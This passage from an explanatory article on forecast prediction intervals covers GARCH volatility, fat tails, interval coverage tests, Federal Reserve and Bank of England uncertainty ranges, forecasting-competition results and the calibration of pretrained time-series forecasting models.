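The first term is the standard formula. The second is positive when the forecast starts in a turbulent period and negative when it starts in a calm one.

### A random walk that starts in turbulence or calm

For a random walk every weight is 1, so the sums have simple forms. With a long-run variance of 1, the variance ratio is

1 + (σₜ₊₁² − 1) × [1 − (α + β)ʰ]/[h(1 − α − β)]

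If the current variance is four times the long-run level, the ratio ten steps ahead is 1 + 3 × (1 − 0.95¹⁰)/0.5 = 3.41. The table also shows a calm start, with variance at half the long-run level. The coverage figures are calculated assuming normal forecast errors.

| Horizon | Variance ratio, turbulent start | Coverage of 95% interval | Variance ratio, calm start | Coverage of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
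| 1 | 4.00 | 67% | 0.50 | 99.4% |
| 10 | 3.41 | 71% | 0.60 | 98.9% |
| 20 | 2.92 | 75% | 0.68 | 98.3% |
| 60 | 1.95 | 84% | 0.84 | 96.7% |
| 250 | 1.24 | 92% | 0.96 | 95.4% |

The calm start uses one half of the long-run variance instead of one quarter because the variance in this model can never fall below ω/(1 − β), which is one third of the long-run level. This minimum limits how much too wide the standard interval can be, but the interval can be far too narrow because the variance has no upper limit. A variance of four times the long-run level is rare with these coefficients, since the standard deviation of σₜ² is about 0.5.

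With correlated shocks, the variance ratio started at 1 and at first rose with the horizon. Here the error in the interval is largest at one step and then shrinks, though more slowly than the turbulence itself. By step 60, the expected variance of a single new shock is only 15% above normal, but the variance of the accumulated error is still almost twice what the standard formula gives, because a random walk retains the large early shocks in full. The missing variance continues to grow with the horizon but never exceeds 60 times the long-run variance of one shock, so it becomes small relative to the total variance, which grows without limit.

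In a series that returns to its mean, the effect of early shocks fades, so the interval returns to its usual width faster. For the AR(1) with coefficient 0.8 and the same turbulent start, the ratio falls from 3.07 at ten steps to 1.16 at 60.

These results depend heavily on α + β. If the sum were 0.99 instead of 0.95, the random walk's ratio at 60 steps would be 3.26 instead of 1.95. The long-run level is also hard to estimate when the sum is close to 1. Engle's two sets of estimates for British inflation differ only slightly in most coefficients, but they imply long-run standard deviations of 1.1% and 1.8%.

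GARCH(1,1) may also make turbulence fade too quickly, since the autocorrelations of market variance decline slowly. *Volatility Forecasting* (Andersen, Bollerslev and colleagues, 2005) describes one remedy, a GARCH model whose long-run variance changes slowly over time.

### Assuming that today's variance will last

Many financial practitioners simplify in the opposite way. They estimate today's variance and multiply it by the number of days, which assumes that current conditions will continue. J.P. Morgan's RiskMetrics system, for example, estimated daily variance as a weighted average of squared returns, with a weight of 6% on the latest and gradually less on older ones.

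Andersen and colleagues show that this rule gives the right variance on average, but it understates risk on calm days and overstates it on turbulent ones. In the random-walk example, it gives a 60-day variance of 240 from the turbulent start, when the correct value is 117. From the calm start it gives 30 instead of 50, so a nominal 95% interval would contain only about 87% of outcomes.

At ten days, today's variance gives the better forecast from both the calm and the turbulent start. At 60 days, the constant long-run variance is clearly better from the calm start. From the turbulent start, today's variance is then too high by a factor of about two, and the long-run variance is too low by about the same factor. The GARCH forecast moves from today's variance to the long-run variance as the horizon lengthens.

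### Fat tails at longer horizons

Even with the right variance, the normal multiplier may be wrong. In a GARCH model with normal zₜ, the one-step error is exactly normal because the forecaster knows its variance. Pascual, Romo and Ruiz (2000), in *Forecasting Returns and Volatilities in GARCH Processes Using the Bootstrap*, point out that the error is not normal at two or more steps. The variance of the later shocks is uncertain when the forecast is made. The error is likely to be large if that variance turns out high and small if it turns out low, so very large and very small errors are both more common than under a normal distribution with the same variance.

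Kurtosis measures this departure and equals 3 for a normal distribution. For the random walk with α = 0.10 and β = 0.85, starting from the long-run variance, the kurtosis of the forecast error is 3.00 at one step, 3.63 at ten, 3.68 at 20, 3.57 at 60 and 3.21 at 250. It eventually falls back towards 3 because the error over a long horizon is the sum of many shocks from different calm and turbulent periods. Andersen and colleagues therefore consider normal multipliers reasonable for changes over long horizons.

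Baillie and Bollerslev (1992), in *Prediction in dynamic models with time-dependent conditional variances*, derived formulas for the moments of the forecast error, such as its variance and kurtosis, when the shocks follow a GARCH(1,1). They allowed for an autoregressive and moving-average structure in the series as well. They then converted the moments into interval limits with a Cornish–Fisher expansion, an approximation that adjusts the normal multiplier for skewness and kurtosis. For a symmetric distribution, the main adjustment is

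corrected multiplier = z + (z³ − 3z)(kurtosis − 3)/24

where z is the normal multiplier. Applied to the random walk at ten steps, this gives:

| Nominal coverage | Normal multiplier | Corrected multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.28 | 1.24 |
| 90% | 1.64 | 1.63 |
| 95% | 1.96 | 2.00 |
| 99% | 2.58 | 2.82 |

The correction for fat tails changes sign at z = √3, which corresponds to coverage of about 92%. Fat tails therefore make the normal interval slightly too wide at 80% and too narrow at 99%, where it would miss about 1.7% of outcomes instead of 1%. At 95%, their effect is small compared with that of using the wrong variance. For the turbulent start, allowing for fat tails raises the ten-step coverage of the standard interval from 71% to about 74%, because more of the errors are small.

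Baillie and Bollerslev illustrated their method with the expected depreciation of foreign currencies. Depreciation over several periods is the sum of the changes in each period, so if those changes are uncorrelated, its variance grows as in the random-walk example.

The distribution of zₜ can also have fat tails. Bollerslev modelled exchange rates and share indices with a GARCH model in which zₜ follows a Student's t distribution, because a GARCH model with normal zₜ often produces too few extreme changes. In the example above, if zₜ has a kurtosis of 10.75 or more, the shocks have infinite kurtosis and the correction is useless.

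Chatfield suggests handling heavy tails by taking the multiplier from the distribution of the residuals. When the variance changes, the raw residuals mix calm and turbulent periods, so the forecaster should first divide each residual by its estimated standard deviation. The resulting multiplier applies only one step ahead, because the shape of the error distribution changes with the horizon.

Pascual and colleagues note that the Cornish–Fisher method needs an assumption about the distribution of zₜ and would be hard to extend beyond GARCH(1,1). Their method resamples past residuals instead. Alexander, Lazar and Stanescu later returned to the approach based on moments. They fitted flexible distributions to formulas for skewness and kurtosis, using almost 30 years of daily data on shares, exchange rates and interest rates.

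A fall in share prices tends to raise their variance more than a rise of the same size. Andersen and colleagues explain that forecast errors several steps ahead are then generally asymmetric, even if each single shock is symmetric. Intervals for share prices therefore need to allow for skewness. If an interval is centred on the forecast, the outcome is more likely to fall outside it on one side than on the other.

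### Correct on average, wrong at particular times

As with market variance, the standard formula still gives the right error variance on average if the long-run variance is constant, because the second term in the GARCH formula averages to zero. The average coverage of its intervals can also be almost right, so the problem is hard to notice.

Suppose the variance is half its long-run average six sevenths of the time and four times that average the rest of the time. A nominal 95% interval one step ahead, based on the long-run variance, contains 99.4% of outcomes in calm periods, 67% in turbulent ones and 94.8% overall. About nine tenths of the misses fall in the turbulent periods, which is probably when a bank or an importer most needs the interval.

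Christoffersen (1998), in *Evaluating interval forecasts*, observed that most earlier work implicitly assumed constant variance, even where the data clearly violated it, and checked only average coverage. His alternative also tests whether misses cluster. An analyst records a 1 for each outcome outside its interval and a 0 for each outcome inside, then calculates two rates:

- the share of 0s followed by a 1
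- the share of 1s followed by a 1

If misses are independent, the two rates should be equal apart from chance. A likelihood-ratio statistic measures how much better two separate rates fit the record than one common rate. The analyst rejects independence at the 5% level if the statistic is above 3.84. Adding a similar statistic for the overall miss rate gives a joint test of coverage and independence, with a threshold of 5.99. Christoffersen demonstrated the method on exchange-rate forecasts of the kind used in risk management.

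Engle's five misses show how little the independence test can detect in a short record. A miss followed four of the 71 quarters without a miss (6%) and one of the five quarters with a miss (20%). The statistic is only 1.1, so the test does not reject independence, even though all five misses fell within ten quarters. The test compares only neighbouring quarters, and most of these misses were two or more quarters apart.

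Christoffersen's original test is also inappropriate when volatility follows a regular cycle, as Clements and Taylor (2003) showed in *Evaluating interval forecasts of high-frequency financial data*. They studied returns within the trading day on futures for the FTSE 100, an index of large British companies, and considered a modified version of the test as well as one based on regression.

The test also requires that forecasts made several steps ahead do not overlap, which greatly reduces the number available. A thousand daily forecasts with a ten-day horizon include only 100 that do not overlap, and correct 95% intervals would miss about five of those 100 outcomes.

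### Recent comparisons

A model with changing variance can still give poor intervals. *A New Perspective of the Meese-Rogoff Puzzle* (2025) compares exchange-rate forecasts with those of a random walk whose variance changes over time. One period ahead, only 1.5% of outcomes fell in the top 2.5% of the random walk's forecast distribution and 4.5% in its top 10%, so its upper limits were too high. A model whose coefficients could also change came closer, with about 2.5% and 8%.

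*Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals* (Cho and Matteson, 2026) compares intervals up to 16 steps ahead with and without a GARCH correction. The data are daily bicycle rentals in Washington, electricity demand in New York State, nitrogen dioxide levels in Pasadena and the flow of the Colorado River. The forecasts came from Chronos, Moirai and TimesFM, three neural networks trained on large collections of time series so that they can forecast a new series without being fitted to it.

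The networks produce their own 80% intervals, whose width already varies over time, so this is a harder comparison than one with the standard formula. Cho and Matteson divided past errors by the spread the network had predicted, fitted GARCH-type models to the results, and widened or narrowed the next intervals accordingly.

They measured coverage in every run of 100 consecutive forecasts and calculated its typical distance from 80%, as a root mean square. Lower is better, but chance alone would produce a distance of about 4 percentage points if misses were independent, and more at longer horizons, where forecasts overlap. The table gives averages over the three networks, in percentage points.

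| Series | Steps 1–4, original | Steps 1–4, corrected | Steps 5–8, original | Steps 5–8, corrected | Steps 9–16, original | Steps 9–16, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle rentals | 7.8 | 4.9 | 8.0 | 6.6 | 8.9 | 8.1 |
| Electricity demand | 8.8 | 5.2 | 10.8 | 6.2 | 12.3 | 7.4 |
| Nitrogen dioxide | 8.1 | 6.4 | 8.9 | 7.9 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| River flow | 10.1 | 6.1 | 13.0 | 8.9 | 17.3 | 11.2 |

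Averaged over the four series, the correction reduced the distance by 35% at one to four steps and by 24% at nine to 16 steps. Some of the gain at long horizons came from correcting average coverage rather than from tracking changes in variance. For example, TimesFM's original intervals for electricity demand contained only 66% of outcomes at nine to 16 steps, and the correction raised this to 80%.

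The bicycle data are better evidence about changing variance, because the original intervals already contained between 78% and 82% of outcomes on average. But their coverage fell below 60% in some periods, mostly in summer, when more people ride and forecast errors are larger. At one to four steps ahead, the correction brought the distance close to what chance alone would produce. At nine to 16 steps, it helped little, even though it widened the typical interval by 9% to 18%.

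Cho and Matteson attribute the weaker results at long horizons partly to GARCH forecasts returning to the long-run variance, which limits the correction beyond about four to eight steps. The correction should fade if the variance itself returns at that rate. But bicycle forecasts have large errors all summer, so a GARCH forecast made in June moves back towards the yearly average too soon. An equation that included the season could avoid this, but it would not help with shifts in variance that last for years and follow no seasonal pattern.

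## Central-bank forecasts: when the size of shocks changes for years

In a GARCH model, variance returns to a fixed long-run level, but in economic forecasting that level can shift and stay there for years. Forecast errors for the US economy became much smaller in the mid-1980s, as a calm period known as the Great Moderation began. Reifschneider and Tulip (2017), in *Gauging the Uncertainty of the Economic Outlook Using Historical Forecasting Errors*, cite an estimate that the Federal Reserve staff's errors in forecasting output growth were about 40% smaller after 1984 than before. Errors for the GDP deflator, a broad measure of prices, fell by between a half and two thirds. Errors for growth and unemployment became much larger again after the financial crisis of 2007–09. The pandemic and the inflation that followed brought further large errors.

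These figures compare root mean squared errors (RMSEs), the square roots of the average squared errors. If errors are normal and average zero, an interval of one RMSE either side of the forecast will contain about 68% of outcomes. If growth errors shrink by 40% and the forecaster keeps using the old RMSE, that interval will contain about 90% of outcomes. If the errors then return to their old size and the forecaster uses the RMSE from the calm period, the interval will contain only about 45%.

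### When the variance has already shifted

Suppose shocks have a standard deviation of 1 in the first half of a record and 2 in the second half. The average variance is (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5, so a forecaster who pools the whole record uses a standard deviation of 1.58. The table shows the coverage of a 95% interval one step ahead, by the part of the record the forecaster used.

| Record used | Interval, either side | Coverage in calm half | Coverage in turbulent half |
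|---|---|---|---|
| Both halves | 3.10 | 99.8% | 88% |
| Calm half only | 1.96 | 95% | 67% |
| Turbulent half only | 3.92 | 99.99% | 95% |

The pooled interval contains 94% of outcomes over the whole record, but if shocks stay large, it will contain only 88% of future ones.

If the new variance lasts, it applies to every future shock and so multiplies the whole sum of squared shock weights. At every horizon, the variance ratio is therefore 4/2.5 = 1.6 for the pooled interval and 4 for the interval based on the calm half. In a GARCH model, the ratio moves back towards 1 as the horizon grows.

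### When the variance keeps drifting

The variance may also go on changing after the forecast date. A common model makes its logarithm a random walk:

log σₜ₊₁² = log σₜ² + ωηₜ₊₁

The ηₜ are independent normal variables with mean zero and variance 1, and ω determines how fast the variance drifts. After h steps, the logarithm has changed by a normal amount with mean zero and variance hω². The exponential of such a variable has an expected value of exp(hω²/2), so

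expected σₜ₊ₕ² = σₜ² exp(hω²/2)

The expected variance grows even though rises and falls are equally likely. If the variance is 1, doubling adds 1 but halving subtracts only 0.5.

With ω = 0.2 per quarter, the standard deviation of the shocks typically changes by about a fifth in a year. The table is for a forecaster who knows today's variance exactly and uses it at every horizon. The first two columns of results are for a series in which each shock lasts one quarter, and the last column is for a random walk.

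| Horizon (quarters) | Variance ratio, one-quarter shocks | Coverage of 95% interval | Variance ratio, random walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.08 | 94% | 1.05 |
| 12 | 1.27 | 92% | 1.14 |
| 20 | 1.49 | 90% | 1.24 |
| 40 | 2.23 | 87% | 1.55 |

The variance ratio grows with the horizon, unlike after a completed shift. It grows more slowly for a random walk because the forecast error also includes all the earlier shocks, which occur when the variance has had less time to drift. At 40 quarters, a normal error with a variance ratio of 2.23 would give coverage of 81%. Actual coverage is 87% because uncertainty about the variance gives the error fat tails.

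### How the Federal Reserve calculates its ranges

The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, publishes its members' projections for growth, unemployment, inflation and interest rates each quarter. It bases the ranges around them on past errors instead of a model's shock weights. Reifschneider and Tulip describe the method:

1. Collect past forecasts from six sources: the committee, the Fed's staff, the Congressional Budget Office, the administration and two surveys of mostly private forecasters.
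2. Group the forecasts by the quarter of publication and the number of years ahead.
3. Calculate each forecaster's RMSE over the last 20 years of outcomes, and average the RMSEs across forecasters.
4. Add and subtract the result from the committee's median projection, which gives a range that should contain about 70% of outcomes.

The table gives the average RMSEs, in percentage points, for forecasts made in the fourth quarter. The RMSEs cover outcomes from 1996 to 2015. The last column gives the standard deviation of the variable itself over the same years.

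| Variable | Current year | One year ahead | Two years ahead | Three years ahead | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 0.88 | 1.75 | 2.20 | 2.19 | 1.8 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.13 | 0.80 | 1.49 | 1.90 | 1.8 |
| Consumer price inflation | 0.24 | 0.98 | 1.07 | 1.02 | 1.0 |
| Three-month interest rate | 0.11 | 1.40 | 1.94 | 2.41 | 2.2 |

If the median projection for unemployment three years ahead is 5%, the range is about 3.1% to 6.9%. Errors for inflation hardly grow after the first year, while errors for unemployment keep growing because shocks to unemployment last longer. At three years, all four RMSEs are at least as large as the variable's standard deviation. Reifschneider and Tulip conclude that the longer forecasts explained little if any of the variation in outcomes.

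Interest-rate forecasts three years ahead were too high by 1.49 points on average, and this bias accounts for 38% of the mean squared error. Reifschneider and Tulip attribute a modest part of the bias to a gradual fall in the normal level of interest rates, which forecasters were slow to recognise. If future forecasts are unbiased, as the symmetric range assumes, the RMSE of 2.41 points is too large a margin of error.

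Readers could confuse these ranges with the spread of the members' projections. The "central tendency" in the Federal Reserve's *Summary of Economic Projections* (2025), for example, leaves out the three highest and three lowest projections. It measures disagreement among members, which can be small even when they are all very uncertain. The St. Louis Fed's *Professional Forecasters’ Past Performance and the 2025 Economic Outlook* compares outcomes from 1993 to 2024 with the high and low forecasts in the Blue Chip survey. Growth fell between them in only 44% of years, and inflation in 56%.

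The Fed may soon change the format of its projections. In June 2026, its chairman, Kevin Warsh, submitted no interest-rate projection and launched a review of the Fed's communications (Saphir, 2026, *Fed chief Warsh skips rate-path ‘dot,’ launches communications review*).

### What happened when the 20-year window moved

Reifschneider and Tulip compared the RMSEs for 1996–2015 with those for 1988–2007, roughly the sample the Fed used when it began publishing them. The RMSEs for growth, unemployment and interest rates were considerably larger in the later sample, while those for inflation had changed little. The ranges the Fed published just before the financial crisis were therefore based mostly on calm years.

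A few extreme years can dominate such a sample because the RMSE squares the errors. Suppose 20 yearly errors have an RMSE of 1. If an error of 5 replaces an error of 1, the RMSE rises to √(44/20) = 1.48, and it drops back when that year leaves the window. Under the Fed's rule, the errors for 2009 stay in the sample through 2029. Reifschneider and Tulip note that using a 20-year window with one financial crisis in it amounts to assuming that such a crisis happens every 20 years.

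The pandemic provides a test on data from after the 1996–2015 sample. In September 2020, the Federal Reserve (2020) published median growth projections for 2020 through 2023. The table compares them with the outcomes that the Federal Reserve (2024) later reported, and with the RMSEs for third-quarter forecasts from the 1996–2015 sample.

| Year | Projected growth (%) | Actual growth (%) | Error (points) | RMSE (points) |
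|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | −3.7 | −1.1 | 2.6 | 1.26 |
| 2021 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 1.4 | 1.96 |
| 2022 | 3.0 | 0.7 | −2.3 | 2.05 |
| 2023 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 0.6 | 2.10 |

Two of the four outcomes fell outside a range of one RMSE. The largest miss relative to the RMSE was for 2020, even though little more than three months of the year remained. Later data revisions may account for part of that error. Four outcomes from one forecast date can't establish coverage, but they show that an unusual period can make even the shortest forecast much less reliable than its record suggests.

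Reifschneider and Tulip also measured coverage over the 1996–2015 sample. Depending on the horizon, the range contained between 63% and 78% of outcomes for growth and between 73% and 85% for unemployment. They simulated correlated normal errors to see how far coverage could differ from 68% by chance, and at almost all horizons the difference was not significant. They acknowledge that this is weak evidence, because 20 years of correlated errors contain little information. The test also measured coverage on the same errors used to set the width of the range. A forecaster in 2007 had only the earlier, smaller RMSEs for growth and unemployment, and ranges based on them would have contained fewer of the outcomes that followed.

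The Fed supplements the ranges by asking each member whether uncertainty is higher than, lower than or similar to that of the past 20 years. From October 2007 to March 2013, a large majority considered growth and unemployment more uncertain than usual. Readers can take such answers as a warning that the published range is too narrow, but they can't tell from them by how much.

### The Bank of England's fan charts

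Since the mid-1990s, the Bank of England has published fan charts, which surround the central forecast with shaded bands that widen with the horizon. The Bank expects the outcome to fall within the darkest band 30% of the time and within the whole fan 90% of the time. For many years it based the fan on past errors and its policymakers' judgement, and it could make one side wider if they thought the risks were uneven. Reifschneider and Tulip mention that earlier researchers had questioned the accuracy of those judgements of uneven risk.

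After making large errors in forecasting inflation, the Bank asked Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, to review its methods. The Bank of England (2024) published his review in April 2024. MNI's *Bernanke review tells BOE to shift to scenario analysis* quotes his view that the fan charts have "weak conceptual foundations" and "receive little attention from the public". Bernanke recommended dropping them and using scenarios more, which describe what would happen under particular assumptions. The Bank accepted all twelve recommendations.

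*Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) reports that the Bank's inflation forecasts remained accurate relative to common benchmarks. If the benchmarks also made large errors, a likely explanation is larger shocks rather than poor forecasting. A forecast can therefore still compare well with benchmarks while the interval around it becomes much too narrow. Aikman, Bidder and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK*, found that the Bank's inflation fans had been relatively well calibrated, meaning that outcomes fell in each part of the fan about as often as stated. The growth fans were less well calibrated. In some respects, especially for extreme outcomes, the Bank's fans were less accurate than a statistical method that estimates each part of the range from current conditions.

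Reuters (2026) reported that the Bank of England replaced its single forecast with three scenarios in April 2026 because of uncertainty over the Iran war. By November it was again publishing a central projection with fan charts, alongside two scenarios. According to its November *Monetary Policy Report* (2026), the Bank now bases the width of the fans only on forecast errors since 2004, excluding those made during the pandemic. It no longer adjusts the fans for uneven risks.

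The scenarios suggest uneven risks. The central projection for inflation at the end of 2027 is 4.0%. In one scenario, energy prices rise sharply again and inflation is 1.5 points higher, at 5.5%. In the other, demand weakens and inflation is only 0.4 points lower, at 3.6%. The scenarios have no probabilities attached, so nobody can later check their coverage.

A fan based on average past errors also can't adjust to current conditions. Between July and November, the Bank raised its projection for inflation at the end of 2027 from 2.1% to 4.0%. This 1.9-point revision is nearly twice the typical error in forecasting US inflation one year ahead.

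The Bank leaves out the pandemic errors because it considers the period exceptional. The fan therefore describes uncertainty assuming no comparable event occurs, and its coverage will be below 90% if such events recur. Reifschneider and Tulip report that the European Central Bank excluded all errors larger than two standard deviations. Even if errors were normal, this exclusion would reduce the estimated standard deviation by 12%, and a 95% interval based on it would contain about 91.5% of outcomes.

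### How much history to use

A longer record provides more forecast errors, but the oldest ones may date from a time when the economy behaved differently. Suppose again that the standard deviation of shocks rises from 1 to 2 and stays there. The table shows the coverage of a 95% interval one year ahead if the forecaster estimates the average variance over the window exactly.

| Years since the shift | Coverage, 20-year window | Coverage, 10-year window |
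|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 74% | 78% |
| 5 | 81% | 88% |
| 10 | 88% | 95% |
| 20 | 95% | 95% |

The shorter window also gives a less precise estimate. With n independent normal errors, the estimated standard deviation has a standard error of about 1/√(2n) of its value, which is 16% for 20 errors and 22% for ten. Ten years after shocks double in size, the 20-year window understates the standard deviation by 21%, and sampling error adds a further 15% of the true value. The square root of the sum of their squares gives a typical total error of 26%, compared with 22% for the ten-year window. The shorter window is therefore only slightly better, even after a shift this large. If shocks had grown by only 40%, the 20-year window would be slightly better, with a total error of about 20%.

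Long records are more useful at longer horizons. Yearly forecasts of unemployment three years ahead overlap, so a 20-year window contains only six or seven that are separate. Having a third as many independent errors makes the sampling error 1.7 times as large. As a result, the 20-year window is more accurate than the shorter one even ten years after shocks double in size, with a total error of roughly 33% compared with 39%. Both windows also take longer to reflect the change at this horizon, because errors made up entirely of the new, larger shocks appear only after three years.

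Using several forecasters does little to solve the shortage of data. Reifschneider and Tulip found correlations of 0.85 to 0.98 between different forecasters' errors, so six forecasters provide far less than six times as much information as one.

Reifschneider and Tulip consider 20 years a reasonable compromise, partly because it is easy to explain. The Fed's staff produce a different set of ranges by simulating a model of the US economy with shocks drawn from a much longer record, starting in the late 1960s. Reifschneider and Tulip argue that a long record is less of a problem in these simulations, because the model accounts for some of the changes in the economy, such as those in monetary policy. The two methods give ranges of similar width, but the simulations imply somewhat more uncertainty about inflation and less about unemployment, as one would expect from a record that includes the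 high inflation of the 1970s.

### Estimating the variance as it changes

A forecaster can also avoid choosing between old and recent errors by estimating a variance that changes over time. Clark, McCracken and Mertens (2017), in *Modeling Time-Varying Uncertainty of Multiple-Horizon Forecast Errors*, studied how to do this for published forecasts when the forecasters' own model is unknown. They used the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which gives forecasts for several horizons each quarter and is one of the two surveys in the Fed's calculation.

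Errors at different horizons are connected through forecast revisions. Suppose forecasters predict unemployment of 5.0% for a quarter one year ahead. They later revise this to 5.3%, 5.2%, 5.6% and 5.7%, and the outcome is 5.8%. The error of 0.8 points is the sum of the four revisions and the final surprise:

0.3 − 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.8

If forecasters use all available information, they cannot predict their own revisions, so revisions made in different quarters are uncorrelated. The variance of the one-year error is then the sum of the variances of its five parts. This holds even if the original series has correlated shocks, because the forecasters have already allowed for that correlation. But if they react too slowly to news, successive revisions tend to go in the same direction, and the sum understates the variance of the error.

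Revisions also provide information sooner than forecast errors do. A forecaster must wait a year to observe a one-year error but gets a new revision each quarter at every horizon the survey covers. If revisions suddenly become larger, the forecaster can widen the one-year interval at once. These frequent revisions ease the shortage of independent errors at long horizons, but only at horizons the survey covers.

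Clark and colleagues pooled the errors from different horizons in a stochastic volatility model, in which the variance follows its own random process. They found that this model measured the uncertainty of the survey forecasts more accurately than methods with a constant variance, and they suggested applying it to the Federal Open Market Committee's own projections. Reifschneider and Tulip chose not to let the variance change over time. They argued that the main purpose of the ranges is to show the public that the outlook is very uncertain, and that a more complicated method could make the ranges harder to understand.

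An isolated extreme event is difficult for both approaches. After one huge error, a model with a drifting variance will usually widen its intervals for some time, because a single bad quarter initially looks the same as the start of a turbulent decade. A 20-year average reacts less at first, but the error affects every interval for the next 20 years.

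## Large forecasting studies: how often the intervals held

Central banks forecast only a few series, and their errors overlap, so the coverage of their intervals is hard to measure. Forecasting competitions provide far more outcomes. The organisers collect many series, hold back the last part of each, and compare it with the forecasts. The best known are the M-competitions, which the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis started in 1982 with 1,001 series. M3 used 3,003 series and M4 used 100,000.

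Intervals for the M-competition and M3 data have usually been too narrow. *A state space framework for automatic forecasting using exponential smoothing methods* (Hyndman, Koehler and colleagues, 2000) matched each of a broad range of exponential smoothing methods to a model that gives the same forecasts, so that intervals can be computed for all of them. It applied the methods to both data sets. Hyndman reports in *Prediction intervals too narrow*, on his blog Hyndsight, that nominal 95% intervals in the version published in 2002 contained between 71% and 87% of outcomes. If the errors were normal and centred on zero, that coverage means their variance was between 1.7 and 3.4 times what the formula gave.

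### Coverage by horizon

*Confidence Intervals* (Makridakis, Hibon and colleagues, 1987) studied the 1,001 series of the first competition. The share of observations outside the intervals was about as expected in the period used to fit the models, but much higher in the forecast period for the great majority of series, horizons and methods.

*A Simple Method of Computing Prediction Intervals for Time Series Forecasts* (Gardner, 1988) gives coverage at each horizon for the same series. Gardner forecast using exponential smoothing with a trend that gradually levels off. He ran each fitted model through the past data and measured the variance of its errors separately at one step, two steps and so on, instead of using the standard formula. The table gives the coverage of 95% intervals built from these variances and the normal multiplier.

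| Steps ahead | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 12 | 18 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual coverage | 86% | 84% | 82% | 78% | 72% | 76% | 77% | 74% | 78% |

All the series contribute to the first six steps, so the fall in coverage from 86% to 72% is a real effect of the horizon. Coverage rises after that because the forecasts for yearly series, which had the worst intervals, stop at six steps. In a sample of 111 series, coverage was 63% for yearly data, 72% for quarterly and 80% for monthly. Beyond eight steps only monthly series remain, and coverage stays near 77% with no clear trend.

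The statistician Peter Ellis tested automatic exponential smoothing and ARIMA models on the M3 series in *Forecast Combination* (2016), on freerangestats.info. Nominal 95% intervals contained 90% of outcomes with exponential smoothing and 88% with ARIMA. Coverage was better for series with longer forecast periods. Ellis attributed this to random shocks gradually outweighing the error from a wrong model. But the forecast period in M3 is six steps for yearly series, eight for quarterly and 18 for monthly, so the pattern may only mean that monthly series had better intervals. In his later slides, *Prediction intervals for ensemble time series forecasts*, Ellis confirms that coverage is more accurate for more frequent data. He cites the same finding from *The tourism forecasting competition* (Athanasopoulos, Hyndman and colleagues, 2011), which used 1,311 series.

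*The M4 Competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) compared 61 methods and evaluated intervals as well as point forecasts. The organisers scored intervals with the mean scaled interval score (MOFC, *M4 competition*). For a 95% interval, this score adds the width to 40 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside the interval, then divides the sum by a measure of how much the series normally changes. Before that division, an interval of width 4 scores 4 if it contains the outcome and 24 if the outcome falls outside it by 0.5. Lower scores are better, so very wide intervals score badly even when they contain the outcome.

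The best M4 intervals were much better than those in earlier competitions. *The M4 Competition* (2018), the organisers' first summary of the results, reports that the two most accurate methods were also remarkably successful at specifying 95% intervals. According to the University of Nicosia's *The M Competitions and Their Far Reaching Contributions*, the most precise intervals came from the winner, Slawek Smyl of Uber, who combined a statistical method with machine learning. The organisers give results overall, by data frequency and by subject, but these averages each cover many horizons.

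### Pretrained models

*Beyond Accuracy* (Adler, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested five pretrained forecasting models: Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM, Moirai 2.0, TiRex and YingLong. It compared them with ARIMA and with N-BEATS, a neural network trained on each dataset. The six datasets included hourly counts of reviews, daily shop sales, crime reports and monthly patents.

The study measured the gap between the share of outcomes that should fall below the model's limit and the share that did, averaged over nine levels from 10% to 90%. For the pretrained models, the average gap was generally close to or below 5 percentage points, except on the patent data, where every method did badly. The gap grew with the horizon, but for reviews, shop sales and crime it was still close to or below 5 points at 64 steps. ARIMA and N-BEATS had large gaps at all horizons.

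A gap of 5 percentage points is small compared with the competition results, but it can still matter. If 15% of outcomes fall beyond each limit of an 80% interval, instead of 10%, the interval contains only 70% of outcomes. The shop-sales result also overstates how well two of the models, Moirai 2.0 and YingLong, perform, because their training sets included those data.

Pretrained models can produce intervals that are too narrow at long horizons for a reason unrelated to the shocks. Each model forecasts a limited number of steps at once and must use its own forecasts as input to go further. Chronos-Bolt and TimesFM feed back only the mean or median, as if it were an observed value, so they lose the uncertainty accumulated up to that point. A model that did this after 64 steps of a random walk would use an error variance of 1 at step 65 when the correct value is 65, and its 95% interval would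 contain 19% of outcomes. Moirai 2.0 continues separately from several points of the forecast distribution, which preserves more of the uncertainty but takes more computation.

*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) warns against pooling horizons when measuring coverage. If a 90% interval contains 98% of outcomes at half the horizons and 82% at the other half, pooled coverage is 90%. The study also tested a correction fitted to the earliest 20% of forecasts and applied to the later ones. The correction reduced the average error at individual horizons in 62% of model-dataset combinations, with the largest gains where the original intervals were worst. *A Survey of Post-Training in Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) identifies dependence over time, changing conditions and correlated errors across horizons as the main difficulty for such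 corrections.

### How much correlated or changing shocks explain

Chatfield lists five possible reasons for narrow intervals:

- the shocks are not normal
- the forecast depends on other variables, which the forecaster must also predict
- the analyst has chosen the wrong model
- the analyst has to estimate the parameters
- the model changes over time

Correlated shocks are not a separate item, because Chatfield treats correlated residuals as a sign of a wrong model.

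Gardner's results suggest that correlation explains little of the shortfall in coverage. At one step the error is a single shock, so there are no cross terms between shocks to leave out, yet coverage was 9 points too low, more than half the average shortfall of 17 points. At longer horizons, Gardner's variances include the effect of any correlation in the fitting period because he measured the errors directly, but coverage still fell to 72% at six steps.

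Gardner also reports that Lusk and Belhadjali calculated 95% intervals from ARIMA models for the sample of 111 series, and that these contained about 80% of outcomes. Gardner's own intervals for the same sample, which used the variance measured at each horizon, contained 79%. The comparison is rough because the forecasting models differ, but if missing correlation were the main problem, Gardner's intervals should have contained noticeably more of the outcomes.

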